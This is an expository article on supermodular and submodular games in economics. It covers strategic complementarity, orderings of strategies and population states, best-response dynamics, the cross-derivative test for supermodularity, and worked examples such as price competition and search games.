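# Supermodular and submodular games: strategic complementarity, the payoff-derivative tests, and convergence to equilibrium

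## Ordered strategies, best responses and population states

In a supermodular game, strategies are ordered from low to high, and a higher choice by one player makes higher choices relatively more attractive to the others. Firms that set prices for competing products often play such a game, because a rival's price rise makes raising one's own price more worthwhile. So do traders deciding how hard to search for partners, since effort is more productive when others are searching too. Donald Topkis introduced these games in 1979 in terms of costs to be minimised, so they are also called "submodular games". Work by Xavier Vives and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in 1990 made them a standard tool of economics. The ordering makes equilibria unusually easy to find and often guarantees that players who adjust step by step will reach one.

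### Games and equilibrium

A finite game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a list of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every strategy profile, meaning a combination of all the players' choices. In the game below, two players each pick strategy 1 or strategy 2 (say, an older and a better technical standard) and earn something only if their picks match. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

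| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the others' strategies. Here the best response to 1 is 1, and the best response to 2 is 2. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) are both Nash equilibria. Both players would prefer (2, 2), but (1, 1) is still an equilibrium because a player who changes strategy alone gets 0 instead of 1.

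In a third equilibrium, each player randomises, picking strategy 1 with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, strategy 1 earns 2/3 on average and strategy 2 earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so neither player has a reason to prefer either strategy. Equilibria in which no player randomises are called pure.

The joint best response to a strategy profile is the set of profiles in which each player's strategy is a best response to the original profile. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to its own joint best response, and this form of the definition is useful for studying adjustment. *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (2024) follows Topkis in using the map from each profile to its joint best response.

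### Putting strategies and profiles in order

Prices, effort levels and armament levels have a natural order, as does any strategy set numbered 1, 2, …, n. Strategy profiles are usually ordered componentwise, as in Neary (2026), *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*. Profile y is at least as high as profile x if no player's strategy is lower in y than in x. For example, (2, 2) is higher than (1, 2), but (1, 2) and (2, 1) are not comparable because each is higher for one player and lower for the other.

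A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least element above both, their join, and a greatest element below both, their meet. If the profiles of a two-player game are plotted as points on a grid, any two incomparable points are opposite corners of a rectangle, with their join at the top right corner and their meet at the bottom left. For lists of numbers, the join takes the larger entry in each position and the meet takes the smaller (Yildiz, 2024, *Supermodular Games*), so the same calculation works with more players. The join of (1, 3) and (2, 1) is (2, 3), and their meet is (1, 1).

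### Games played by whole populations

Many strategic situations involve thousands of people, each of whom has little effect on the others. A commuter choosing a route to work cares how many other drivers are on each road but not who they are, and one more car doesn't noticeably change anyone's journey. *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2009), the standard book-length treatment, models such settings with a continuum of agents. This idealization is reasonable when each person's effect on the others is small, or when people ignore that effect.

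For a single population with strategies 1 to n, the population state is the list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the share of the population choosing strategy i. The shares are nonnegative and add up to one. A population game is a continuous function F that gives the payoff Fᵢ(x) to each strategy i in each state x. A state x is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns at least as high a payoff as every other strategy, meaning that Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for all j whenever xᵢ > 0.

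In the standard case, members of the population meet at random in pairs to play a two-player game with payoff matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to a player who chooses i against an opponent who chooses j. Someone using strategy i meets a user of strategy j with probability xⱼ, so their expected payoff is the sum of Aᵢⱼxⱼ over all j, or F(x) = Ax in matrix form. In the technical standards example above, F(x) = (x₁, 2x₂). The equilibria are the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 1/3), which match the three equilibria of the two-player game.

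Payoffs need not be linear in the shares. In traffic models, the delay on a road barely changes until the road becomes congested, then climbs quickly.

When people occupy different roles, such as buyers and sellers, each role gets its own population, with its own strategies and total mass. The population state, which Sandholm calls the social state, then lists the shares in every population. Suppose agents from two populations are matched to play a two-player game, with population 1 in the row role and population 2 in the column role. If the row and column players' payoff tables are U¹ and U², and the two populations' shares are x¹ and x², then the payoffs are F¹ = U¹x² and F² = (U²)′x¹, where the prime swaps rows and columns. In this game, an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what members of their own population do.

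The number of populations can change the equilibria. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource. Two hawks fight and get −1 each, two doves share and get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0. With one population, in which x_H and x_D are the shares of hawks and doves, hawks earn 2x_D − x_H and doves earn x_D, so the only equilibrium is half hawks and half doves. With two populations, there are also equilibria in which one population is all hawks and the other all doves. Sandholm notes that, in general, matching within one population yields only the symmetric equilibria of the underlying two-player game, while matching with one population per role yields all of them.

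### When one population state is higher than another

To say that a population chooses "higher strategies", we need an order on its states. The stochastic dominance order places state y above state x if, for every strategy level, the share of the population playing above that level is at least as large at y as at x. With several populations, this must hold in each one. Comparing the share of each strategy separately would not work, because the shares add up to one, so one can rise only if another falls.

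Take two states of a population with three strategies.

| State | Share on 1 | Share on 2 | Share on 3 | Share above 1 | Share above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.5 |

The last two columns hold the tail sums, which form a list written Σx in the literature. Both tail sums are larger at y than at x, so y dominates x, even though fewer people choose strategy 2 at y.

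The gaps between the tail sums are the shares that must move up each step to turn x into y. Moving a share of 0.2 from strategy 1 to strategy 2 turns x into (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and then moving 0.3 from strategy 2 to strategy 3 gives y. These amounts are the differences 0.7 − 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.2. Whenever one state dominates another, a series of such one-step upward moves leads from the lower state to the higher one. The columns of a companion matrix, Σ̃, represent these moves.

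Not every pair of states is comparable. The state z = (0.6, 0, 0.4) has tail sums 0.4 and 0.4, so it is below x at the first level and above it at the second. The two states still have a join and a meet. The join takes the larger tail sum at each level, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives the state (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The meet takes the smaller, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The lowest state has everyone on strategy 1, and the highest has everyone on strategy n.

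### Two ways of adjusting

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but the definition does not specify how players reach one. The simplest model of that process is simultaneous best-response iteration, in which every player switches in each round to a best response to the previous round's profile. If a player has several best responses, the process needs a rule for choosing among them, such as always taking the lowest.

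In the game of technical standards, players who best respond simultaneously stay at (1, 1) or (2, 2) if they start there. From (1, 2), each player switches to the other's current choice, so the next profile is (2, 1). The following round returns them to (1, 2), and they alternate between these two profiles forever. If they took turns, the first to move would match the other and play would stop. Neary lists three common revision protocols: one randomly selected player moves per period, each player moves independently with some fixed probability, or everybody moves at once.

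The order of moves also matters in larger games. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) cites a result by Heinrich and colleagues that, in games with randomly drawn payoffs, sequential best responses converge when the next player to move is chosen at random but generally fail to reach equilibrium when players move in a fixed rotation.

Best responses can still cycle in most two-player games when the players take turns. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies two players with n strategies each who alternate best responses under independent random payoffs. On average, such a game has one pure equilibrium, however large n is. The expected number of loops that can trap the players, counting each pure equilibrium as a loop, grows like half the logarithm of n, and the longest loop has length of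 order √n. Some payoff structures make cycling impossible in games of any size. For example, when the two players always receive identical payoffs, the only loops are the pure equilibria.

Populations adjust gradually under the best response dynamic, which Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced in 1991. Each agent gets chances to revise at a constant rate, and each time switches to a strategy that is optimal at the current state. The state x follows ẋ ∈ B(x) − x, where ẋ is its rate of change and B(x) is the set of all states that put weight only on best responses to x. The population therefore heads straight towards a state in B(x), slowing as it gets closer. The formula uses ∈ rather than = because several directions are possible when best responses tie.

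In the game of technical standards, let d be the share of the population playing strategy 2. Strategy 2 is the better choice when 2d > 1 − d, or d > 1/3. If d starts below 1/3, it shrinks to e⁻ᵗd₀ by time t, where d₀ is the initial share, and if it starts above 1/3, it grows to 1 − e⁻ᵗ(1 − d₀). After one unit of time, an initial share of 25% falls to about 9%, while an initial share of 40% rises to about 78%. At exactly 1/3 the equation has many solutions, in which the population can stay put, leave at once in either direction, or leave after any delay.

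Gradual adjustment can also remove the endless mismatch. Suppose each role has its own population, with everyone in the first starting on strategy 1 and everyone in the second on strategy 2. Each population begins to move towards the other's strategy. After about 0.41 units of time, a third of the first population has switched to strategy 2, and two thirds of the second population is still on it. From then on, strategy 2 is the best response for the second population too, so it moves back, and both populations end up on strategy 2.

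### What it means to settle

Theorems about supermodular games distinguish several senses of "settling". The definitions here are Sandholm's and apply to sets of states as well as single states. A state is Lyapunov stable if solutions that start close enough to it stay near it. It is attracting if solutions that start close enough converge to it. It is asymptotically stable if it is both Lyapunov stable and attracting, and neither of these properties implies the other. For example, if a point moves clockwise round a circle with a single rest point, it converges to the rest point from any start, so the rest point is attracting. But the rest point is not Lyapunov stable, because a point that starts just past it travels round the whole circle before returning.

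A state is globally asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and solutions from every starting point converge to it. Global convergence to equilibrium is weaker, because it requires only that every solution converge to some equilibrium, which may depend on the starting point. In the one-population game of technical standards, every solution converges to an equilibrium, but the two states in which everyone agrees on a standard are both asymptotically stable, so neither is globally asymptotically stable. The mixed equilibrium at d = 1/3 is a rest point, but the population does not return to it after a small push.

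Often the best available result is convergence from almost every starting state. In the strong form that matters for supermodular games, the set of starting states from which the process converges is open, dense and of full measure. Open means that any small enough change to a state in the set leaves it in the set. Dense means that the set has members arbitrarily close to every state, and full measure means that the states outside the set have zero volume. In the example, the process converges to a state of full agreement from every starting state except d = 1/3.

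The best response dynamic does not always converge to equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if a win adds as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts, the dynamic spirals in to the equilibrium with equal shares. If a loss subtracts 2 and a win adds 1, the population ends up circling that equilibrium forever from almost every start. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, observes that there are few general guarantees of convergence outside certain special classes of games. This matters for the use of Nash equilibrium, because with thousands of players it is hard to argue that everyone works out the equilibrium and plays it. *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics* (2024) lists supermodular games among the classes with proofs of convergence, though Sandholm notes that the proof for the exact best response dynamic needs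 further structure on the game. Which conditions on payoffs make such processes settle at equilibrium, from which starting points, and at which of the equilibria?

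## What supermodular and submodular mean in games

Supermodular games are based on a condition called increasing differences, which means that a player gains more from moving to a higher strategy when the other players choose higher strategies. In the game of technical standards, moving from strategy 1 to strategy 2 changes a player's payoff from 1 to 0 if the opponent plays strategy 1, a gain of −1. If the opponent plays strategy 2, the same move changes the payoff from 0 to 2, a gain of 2.

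For the general definition, let u(s, t) be a player's payoff from strategy s when the others play t. The payoff has increasing differences if, whenever s′ is higher than s and t′ is higher than t,

u(s′, t′) − u(s, t′) ≥ u(s′, t) − u(s, t).

The left side is the player's gain from moving up when the others play their higher choice, and the right side is the gain when they play their lower choice. Both can be negative, in which case moving up hurts the player either way, but less when the others are higher. The condition also doesn't depend on whether the player benefits when the others move up. A firm profits when a rival raises its price and a country suffers when a rival rearms, yet both can have payoffs with increasing differences.

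### Testing a two-by-two game

With two players and two strategies each, the definition comes down to one inequality per player. Write one player's payoffs as follows.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays 1** | a | b |
| **Player plays 2** | c | d |

The gain from moving up from strategy 1 to strategy 2 is c − a if the opponent plays strategy 1 and d − b if the opponent plays strategy 2. Increasing differences therefore means d − b ≥ c − a, or a + d ≥ b + c, so the payoffs from matching must add up to at least as much as the payoffs from not matching.

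Every two-by-two coordination game passes the test for supermodularity. If (1, 1) and (2, 2) are both Nash equilibria, then a ≥ c and d ≥ b, since otherwise the player would deviate from one of them. Adding these inequalities gives a + d ≥ b + c. This holds whatever the sizes of the payoffs and whichever equilibrium the players prefer.

The Hawk-Dove game is not supermodular when dove is the lower strategy for both players, because moving up to hawk gains 1 against a dove (2 instead of 1) but loses 1 against a hawk (−1 instead of 0). In each of its two pure equilibria, one player plays hawk and the other plays dove. Reversing the order of one player's strategies turns these into equilibria where both players choose their lower strategy or both choose their higher one. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, therefore treats any two-by-two game with two equilibria as a game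 of strategic complementarities.

### When a strategy has several parts

A firm may choose a price, a product's quality and an advertising budget all at once. The choices then have to fit together within the firm as well as with its rivals' choices, and the concept for this is a supermodular function. A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y),

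where x ∧ y is the meet and x ∨ y the join. If the inequality runs the other way, f is submodular.

Suppose a firm earns an extra 1 from improving its product, an extra 1 from advertising it, and an extra 3 from doing both. Let x be improvement alone and y be advertising alone. Their meet is doing neither, worth 0, and their join is doing both, worth 3. Since 1 + 1 ≤ 0 + 3, profit is supermodular, and the two activities are complements. If doing both earned only 1.5, advertising would add 1 to profit on the old product but only 0.5 to profit on the improved one, and the inequality would fail.

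If a strategy is a single number, the inequality always holds with equality, because the meet and join of two numbers are the numbers themselves. Every function of one number is therefore both supermodular and submodular. The definition only restricts f at pairs that are not comparable.

Supermodularity implies increasing differences. Applying the supermodular inequality to the incomparable pair (s′, t) and (s, t′), whose join is (s′, t′) and whose meet is (s, t), and rearranging gives the inequality for increasing differences. Yildiz states that a function of several players' strategies is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences across players and is supermodular within each player's own strategy set.

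### The definition of a supermodular game

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, call a game supermodular if each player's payoff meets two conditions:

1. For any fixed choices by the others, the payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy.
2. The payoff has increasing differences in the player's own strategy and the others' strategies.

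They add two technical requirements. Each player's strategy set must be a complete lattice, meaning that every collection of strategies in it, even an infinite one, has a join and a meet. Payoffs must be bounded above and satisfy a mild form of continuity. A finite game meets the payoff requirement automatically. If its strategies are single numbers, it also satisfies condition 1, so only increasing differences remains to be checked. For smooth payoffs, condition 1 and increasing differences both become sign conditions on cross-derivatives.

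In a supermodular game, a player's payoff need not be supermodular in the whole strategy profile. With three players, let player 1's payoff be s₁(s₂ + s₃) − s₂s₃. Raising s₁ by one unit adds s₂ + s₃ to the payoff, and this gain increases with each opponent's choice, as the definition requires. The term −s₂s₃ keeps the payoff from being supermodular in the opponents' choices, but it doesn't affect player 1's incentives because it doesn't depend on s₁.

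The lattice requirement rules out some natural strategy sets. Suppose a player divides a budget of 1 between two activities, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The plans (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the budget, but their join (1, 1) does not. Milgrom and Roberts give this set as a simple example of a non-lattice.

Whether a game is supermodular can also depend on how its strategies are described. In Milgrom and Roberts's arms race, two countries build weapons over several periods. A country's return to additional arms rises with its rival's armament in the same period. The cost of building is convex, meaning that each further weapon built in a period costs more than the last, so a higher stock in one period also raises the country's return to a higher stock in adjacent periods. The game is supermodular if strategies list the stock of arms in each period, but not if they list each period's new investment.

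### How the idea developed

Economists studied complementarity within one person's choices long before they studied it between players. Vives traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who described in 1881 how the marginal value of one action can rise with the level of the same agent's other actions. In 1985, Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic complements", for games in which best responses rise with the other players' choices, and "strategic substitutes", for games in which they fall.

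Topkis had by then developed the theory of maximising supermodular functions in a 1978 paper and applied it to equilibrium in his 1979 paper on submodular games. Vives brought the theory into industrial economics, first in 1985 and then in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* (1990). Proofs that an equilibrium exists had usually assumed quasiconcave payoffs, meaning that the strategies giving a player at least a given payoff form a set without gaps. Vives used lattices and monotonicity instead, so he could include choices that come only in whole units.

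Milgrom and Roberts, also in 1990, slightly weakened the definition and greatly extended the list of examples. In their account of bank runs, each depositor has a stronger incentive to withdraw money as more of the others withdraw. Technology adoption has the same structure, since a communication system is often more useful to a new user when it already has many users. They also showed that the theory covers some games whose payoffs are not supermodular in their original form.

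### Submodular costs and submodular payoffs

In Topkis's cost-based definition, each player's cost is submodular in the player's own strategy, and the extra cost of moving up falls, or at least does not rise, when the others move up. Treating a payoff as a negative cost, u = −c, turns this into the modern definition in one line:

c(x) + c(y) ≥ c(x ∧ y) + c(x ∨ y) becomes u(x) + u(y) ≤ u(x ∧ y) + u(x ∨ y).

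The same change of sign turns decreasing differences in costs into increasing differences in payoffs, so Topkis's submodular games are the same as later authors' supermodular games.

Researchers who study control problems, which are usually framed as minimising a cost, still use Topkis's sense. In *Nonzero-Sum Submodular Monotone-Follower Games*, Dianetti and Ferrari study games in which players can push random processes in only one direction and each player faces a minimisation problem "with submodular costs". *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities* (2024), which concerns mean-field games, an approximation of games among very many small players, uses both terms in the phrase "supermodularity (or submodularity for minimization problems)".

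Other economists apply "submodular" to payoffs, which reverses the meaning. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, defines a game as submodular if each player's utility "exhibits decreasing differences". Actions are then strategic substitutes, meaning that a player gains less from raising their own action as the others raise theirs.

Both kinds of game appear in Kambhampati's model, in which a manager pays two workers on separate tasks. Suppose a worker who succeeds earns w₁₁ if the other also succeeds and w₁₀ if the other fails, and a worker who fails earns nothing. If the other worker succeeds with probability q, success is worth q·w₁₁ + (1 − q)·w₁₀ on average. With a team bonus, such as w₁₁ = 0.50 and w₁₀ = 0.25, this value rises from 0.25 to 0.50 as q goes from 0 to 1. Each worker then has more reason to choose an action with a high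 chance of success if the other does so, and the game is supermodular. If the manager swaps the two wages to reward outdoing a colleague, the value falls as q rises, and the game is submodular in Kambhampati's sense.

A paper on submodular games may be about strategic complements or strategic substitutes, depending on whether the players are minimising or maximising their objective functions.

### Submodular functions of groups and of resources

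In cooperative game theory, a submodular game assigns a cost or profit to each group of players, called a coalition, and has no strategies. Coalitions form a lattice under inclusion, with union as the join and intersection as the meet, so the definition of a submodular function applies directly.

Suppose that connecting one town to a water supply costs 10, connecting two together costs 15 and connecting three costs 18. This cost function is submodular because a town adds less to the cost when it joins a larger group. The core is the set of ways to divide the 18 so that no coalition of towns would pay less on its own. If the towns join one after another and each pays the cost it adds, they pay 10, 5 and 3. This division is in the core because no town pays more than 10 and no pair pays more than 15.

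Here too, authors who work with profits reverse the sign. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) calls a value function v submodular "if -v is supermodular", and calls profit games with supermodular value functions "convex". Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games*, define the core for revenue and reverse the inequalities for costs. Bando (2026) writes in *Cores of 3-distant convex games* that "Convex cooperative games have a nonempty core", which Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971. He also showed that assigning each player the amount it adds to the total on joining, as with the towns, always gives a division in the core.

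Engineers who design teams of sensors or robots use "submodular game" in yet another way. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) uses the heading "Submodular games" for problems with a "non-decreasing and submodular objective function". In its set cover games, for example, the system gets a site's full value once one agent covers it, and further agents add nothing. The objective belongs to the designer, who chooses payoffs to guide the agents.

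That choice determines how the agents' incentives interact. Under one rule, an agent earns a site's value only if no other agent covers it, so one agent's presence removes the others' reason to go there. Under another rule, an agent earns the full value regardless, so the agents' incentives do not interact. The welfare function is submodular under both rules. Researchers usually study how far the worst pure equilibrium falls short of the best possible outcome. If all agents can observe one another, the best rule for set cover games guarantees about 63% of the optimum. Singh and Brown prove that if even one agent cannot observe another, no rule can guarantee more than half.

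### Ordinal complementarity

Increasing differences depends on the size of gains, but a best response depends only on which payoff is larger. A strictly increasing transformation of a player's payoffs, such as taking logarithms, preserves every comparison between two pure strategies but can create or remove increasing differences. Milgrom and Roberts observed that their proofs used only such comparisons, so their conclusions also apply to games that become supermodular after such a transformation. Jennifer Reinganum's model of a patent race, for example, is not a supermodular game but becomes one when logarithms replace the payoffs.

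*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) replaced both conditions with ordinal ones, which depend only on how payoffs are ranked. The single-crossing property replaces increasing differences. If moving from s to a higher s′ does not lower the player's payoff when the others play t, it must not lower it when they play something higher, and if it raises the payoff at t, it must also raise it at the higher choice. Quasi-supermodularity replaces supermodularity. It requires that f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ y) imply f(x ∨ y) ≥ f(y), and that the second inequality be strict whenever the first is. Every supermodular function is quasi-supermodular.

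The table below gives one player's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, with defection as strategy 1 and cooperation as strategy 2. Base-2 logarithms of the payoffs are in brackets.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays 1** | 2 (1) | 6 (2.58) |
| **Player plays 2** | 1 (0) | 4 (2) |
| **Gain from moving up** | −1 (−1) | −2 (−0.58) |

The gain from moving up falls from −1 to −2, so the payoffs do not have increasing differences. They do have the single-crossing property, because it only restricts cases where moving up does not lower the payoff, and here moving up always lowers it. After taking logarithms of the payoffs, the gain rises from −1 to −0.58, so the transformed game is supermodular.

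In a two-by-two game, payoffs can satisfy single crossing without increasing differences only if the player has a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that is better whatever the opponent does. If the player's gain from moving up falls as the opponent moves up, single crossing requires the gain to have the same sign against both of the opponent's strategies. With more strategies, single crossing, which is an ordinal condition, can hold without increasing differences even when the player has no dominant strategy. This happens, for example, when the gain from moving up is −2, 4 and 1 against an opponent on levels 1, 2 and 3.

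Most of the theory of pure strategies still holds for the ordinal version. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) extends to the ordinal class all the structural and algorithmic properties that it lists for supermodular games, including the existence of pure equilibria. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) notes that the results often hold for a still broader class, in which each player's highest and lowest best responses rise with the others' strategies, regardless of the form of the payoffs.

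Yu (2024), in *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games*, shows that one of Shannon and Milgrom's supporting theorems from 1994, which links two notions of continuity, is false even for supermodular functions. The counterexample has a lowest strategy, a highest strategy, and infinitely many strategies in between, no two of which are comparable. Shannon and Milgrom had used the theorem to prove that a best choice exists and that the set of best choices is closed under joins and meets. Yu proves the same conclusion differently and under weaker assumptions. The error does not affect finite games.

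### What the ordinal version loses

The main drawback of ordinal complementarity is that it may fail when another term is added to a player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that a player who cooperates receives a reward of 1.5. The gains from moving up change from −1 and −2 to 0.5 and −0.5. Cooperation is now the best response to defection, and defection is the best response to cooperation, so single crossing fails and the best response falls as the opponent moves up. Increasing differences would be preserved, because a reward that depends only on the player's own choice raises every gain by the same amount.

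Quasi-supermodularity has the same weakness. Yu gives an example on a lattice with a bottom strategy, two incomparable middle strategies and a top strategy. A function with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on these strategies, in that order, is supermodular, and one with the values −1, −3, −2 and −5 is quasi-supermodular. Their sum has the values 0, −1, 1 and −1, and it is not quasi-supermodular because it rises from the bottom to the second middle strategy but not from the first middle strategy to the top.

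Expected payoffs are weighted sums, so randomness can also destroy single crossing. In *Aggregating the single crossing property*, Quah and Strulovici work out exactly when sums preserve it, with a view to games in which players are uncertain about one another.

Single crossing can fail when players are matched at random in a population. Suppose half the population is on level 1 and half on level 2. For the earlier player with gains of −2, 4 and 1, the average gain from moving up is then 1. If everyone on level 2 moves to level 3, the new state is higher in the stochastic dominance order, but the average gain drops to −0.5. Increasing differences rules this out, because when the gains rise with each level, no upward shift of the population can lower the average.

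Vives and Vravosinos add that the ordinal properties have no equivalent derivative test, and that they may be lost when a player optimises over some variables first and the analyst studies the remaining ones. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, offer a partial remedy for comparisons between two situations. They show that optimal choices are higher under one objective than under another if some quasi-supermodular objective lies between the two, even if neither is quasi-supermodular itself. Any upward move that raises the payoff under the lower objective must also raise it under the middle one, and any that raises it under the middle one must also raise it under the higher.

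In one example, Amir and Rietzke consider a polluting monopolist that chooses its output and research spending. They compare a tax on emissions, which depend only on output, with a subsidy for research. Profit without either policy is the middle of the three objectives. If that profit is quasi-supermodular, the firm's optimal output and research are at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax, even though adding either policy can destroy quasi-supermodularity. For smooth objectives, comparing first derivatives is enough to order the three.

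## The derivative test when strategies are numbers on a scale

Strategies such as prices, effort and stocks of arms can take any value in a range, and payoffs usually vary smoothly with them. In such games, a player's marginal payoff is the rate at which the payoff changes as the player's own strategy rises. Increasing differences means that this marginal payoff never falls when another player's strategy rises, so its derivative with respect to the other player's strategy, called a cross-derivative, must be zero or positive.

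### The test and its proof

Suppose that each player i chooses one or more numbers, each from a closed interval, and that each payoff uᵢ is twice continuously differentiable. Let sᵢₕ be the h-th number that player i chooses. The game is supermodular exactly when, at every strategy profile,

- ∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢₕ∂sᵢₖ ≥ 0 for any two different variables h and k that player i controls, and
- ∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢₕ∂sⱼₖ ≥ 0 for any variable h of player i and any variable k of another player j.

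Milgrom and Roberts derive the test from a theorem of Topkis about single functions. The proof is short when each of two players chooses one number. For s′ > s and t′ > t,

[u(s′, t′) − u(s, t′)] − [u(s′, t) − u(s, t)] = ∫ₜᵗ′ ∫ₛˢ′ (∂²u/∂s∂t) ds dt.

Increasing differences requires the left side to be nonnegative. If the cross-derivative is never negative, neither is the integral, so the payoff has increasing differences. Conversely, if the cross-derivative is negative at some point, it is also negative on a small rectangle around that point, because it is continuous. The integral over that rectangle is then negative, so increasing differences fails at its corners.

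With more variables, it is enough to raise them one at a time, as Yildiz does. Suppose two strategies x and y of one player are not comparable, so that some variables are higher in x and others in y. Moving from the meet x ∧ y to x raises the variables that are higher in x. Moving from y to the join x ∨ y raises the same variables by the same amounts, but with the other variables already at their higher values. The payoff gain from the second move minus the gain from the first is a sum of double integrals like the one above, one for each pair of a variable higher in x and a variable higher in y. If every cross-derivative is nonnegative, so is the sum, which gives the supermodular inequality. The same argument gives increasing differences when one group of variables is the player's own and the other is everyone else's.

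### Why concavity is not needed

The test places no restriction on ∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢₕ², the second derivative in a player's own variable. The usual textbook method works only if the payoff is concave in the player's own strategy and the best response lies strictly inside the interval. It sets the marginal payoff to zero and differentiates, which gives the slope of the best response as the cross-derivative divided by minus the own second derivative.

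Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and player i's payoff is xᵢxⱼ + xᵢ² − 1.5xᵢ. The cross-derivative is 1, so the game is supermodular. The second derivative with respect to xᵢ is 2, so the payoff is convex in the player's own choice and the best choice is always at one end of the interval. Choosing 0 earns 0 and choosing 1 earns xⱼ − 0.5, so the best response jumps from 0 to 1 as xⱼ passes 0.5. The pure equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both marginal payoffs are zero only at (0.5, 0.5), where each player earns −0.25, the lowest payoff possible against an opponent who chooses 0.5. Looking only for zeros of the marginal payoffs would find this point and miss both equilibria.

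### The Jacobian of marginal payoffs

The Jacobian of marginal payoffs collects all these derivatives in one matrix. When each player's strategy is a single number, the matrix has a row for each player's marginal payoff and a column for each player's strategy. For two players it looks like this.

| | Derivative in x₁ | Derivative in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal payoff of player 1 | ∂²u₁/∂x₁² | ∂²u₁/∂x₁∂x₂ |
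| Marginal payoff of player 2 | ∂²u₂/∂x₂∂x₁ | ∂²u₂/∂x₂² |

The game is supermodular exactly when every entry off the diagonal is nonnegative at every profile. The same is true when players choose several numbers each, provided that every variable has its own row and column. The matrix need not be symmetric, because its rows come from different players' payoffs. (For population games, where the shares must add up to one, the test needs an extra step.)

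### Price competition in full

Two firms sell competing products that cost nothing to produce. A firm that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 12 − 2p + p′ units, so it loses two sales when it raises its price by 1 and gains one when its rival does. Its profit is p(12 − 2p + p′), and its marginal profit with respect to p is 12 − 4p + p′.

The cross-derivative is 1, so the game is supermodular. Setting the marginal profit to zero gives the best response (12 + p′)/4, which rises by a quarter of any increase in the rival's price. In the symmetric equilibrium, 4p = 12 + p, so each firm charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

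If both firms start at a price of 0 and best respond simultaneously, their prices are 3, 3.75 and 3.9375 after one, two and three rounds. The distance to 4 shrinks by a factor of four each round. If they start at 6, their prices fall toward 4, reaching 4.5 and then 4.125.

The Jacobian is [[−4, 1], [1, −4]] at every pair of prices. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies price changes in certain directions, are −3 and −5. If both firms raise their prices by 1, each firm's marginal profit falls by 3. If one firm raises its price by 1 and the other cuts its price by 1, marginal profit falls by 5 for the firm that raised its price and rises by 5 for the other.

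The range of prices matters here because the demand formula gives negative sales when p is high and p′ is low, while real sales stop at zero. Keeping prices between 0 and 6 avoids the problem. If firms could also charge 8, increasing differences would fail: moving from 6 to 8 would change profit by 0 against a rival at 0, since there are no sales at either price, and by −24 against a rival at 4. The limit of 6 doesn't reduce the profit a firm can earn, since the best response to any rival price up to 12 is at most 6.

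Vives and Vravosinos caution that not every game of price competition between substitutes is supermodular. Suppose a firm has a unit cost of 1 and sells p′/p² units when it charges p and its rival charges p′. The cross-derivative of its profit is (2 − p)/p³, which is positive below a price of 2 and negative above it, so profit fails the test. Yet the firm's best response is always 2, so it never falls as the rival's price rises. The logarithm of profit, log(p − 1) − 2 log p + log p′, passes the test because its cross-derivative is zero everywhere.

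Milgrom and Roberts apply the same transformation to a broad class of demand functions. With a constant unit cost c, log profit is log(p − c) plus the logarithm of demand, and the cost term depends only on the firm's own price. The transformed game therefore passes the test if the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%, does not increase as rivals raise their prices. Linear demand meets this condition, as do the logit and constant-elasticity forms that economists often fit to data.

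### The size test and uniqueness

The sign test doesn't determine how many equilibria a game has. In Milgrom and Roberts's model of search, each trader's chance of a match is proportional to their own effort times the total effort of the others. Suppose there are two traders with payoffs xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ³/3 and efforts between 0 and 2. The cross-derivative is 1 and the best response to xⱼ is √xⱼ, so both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria.

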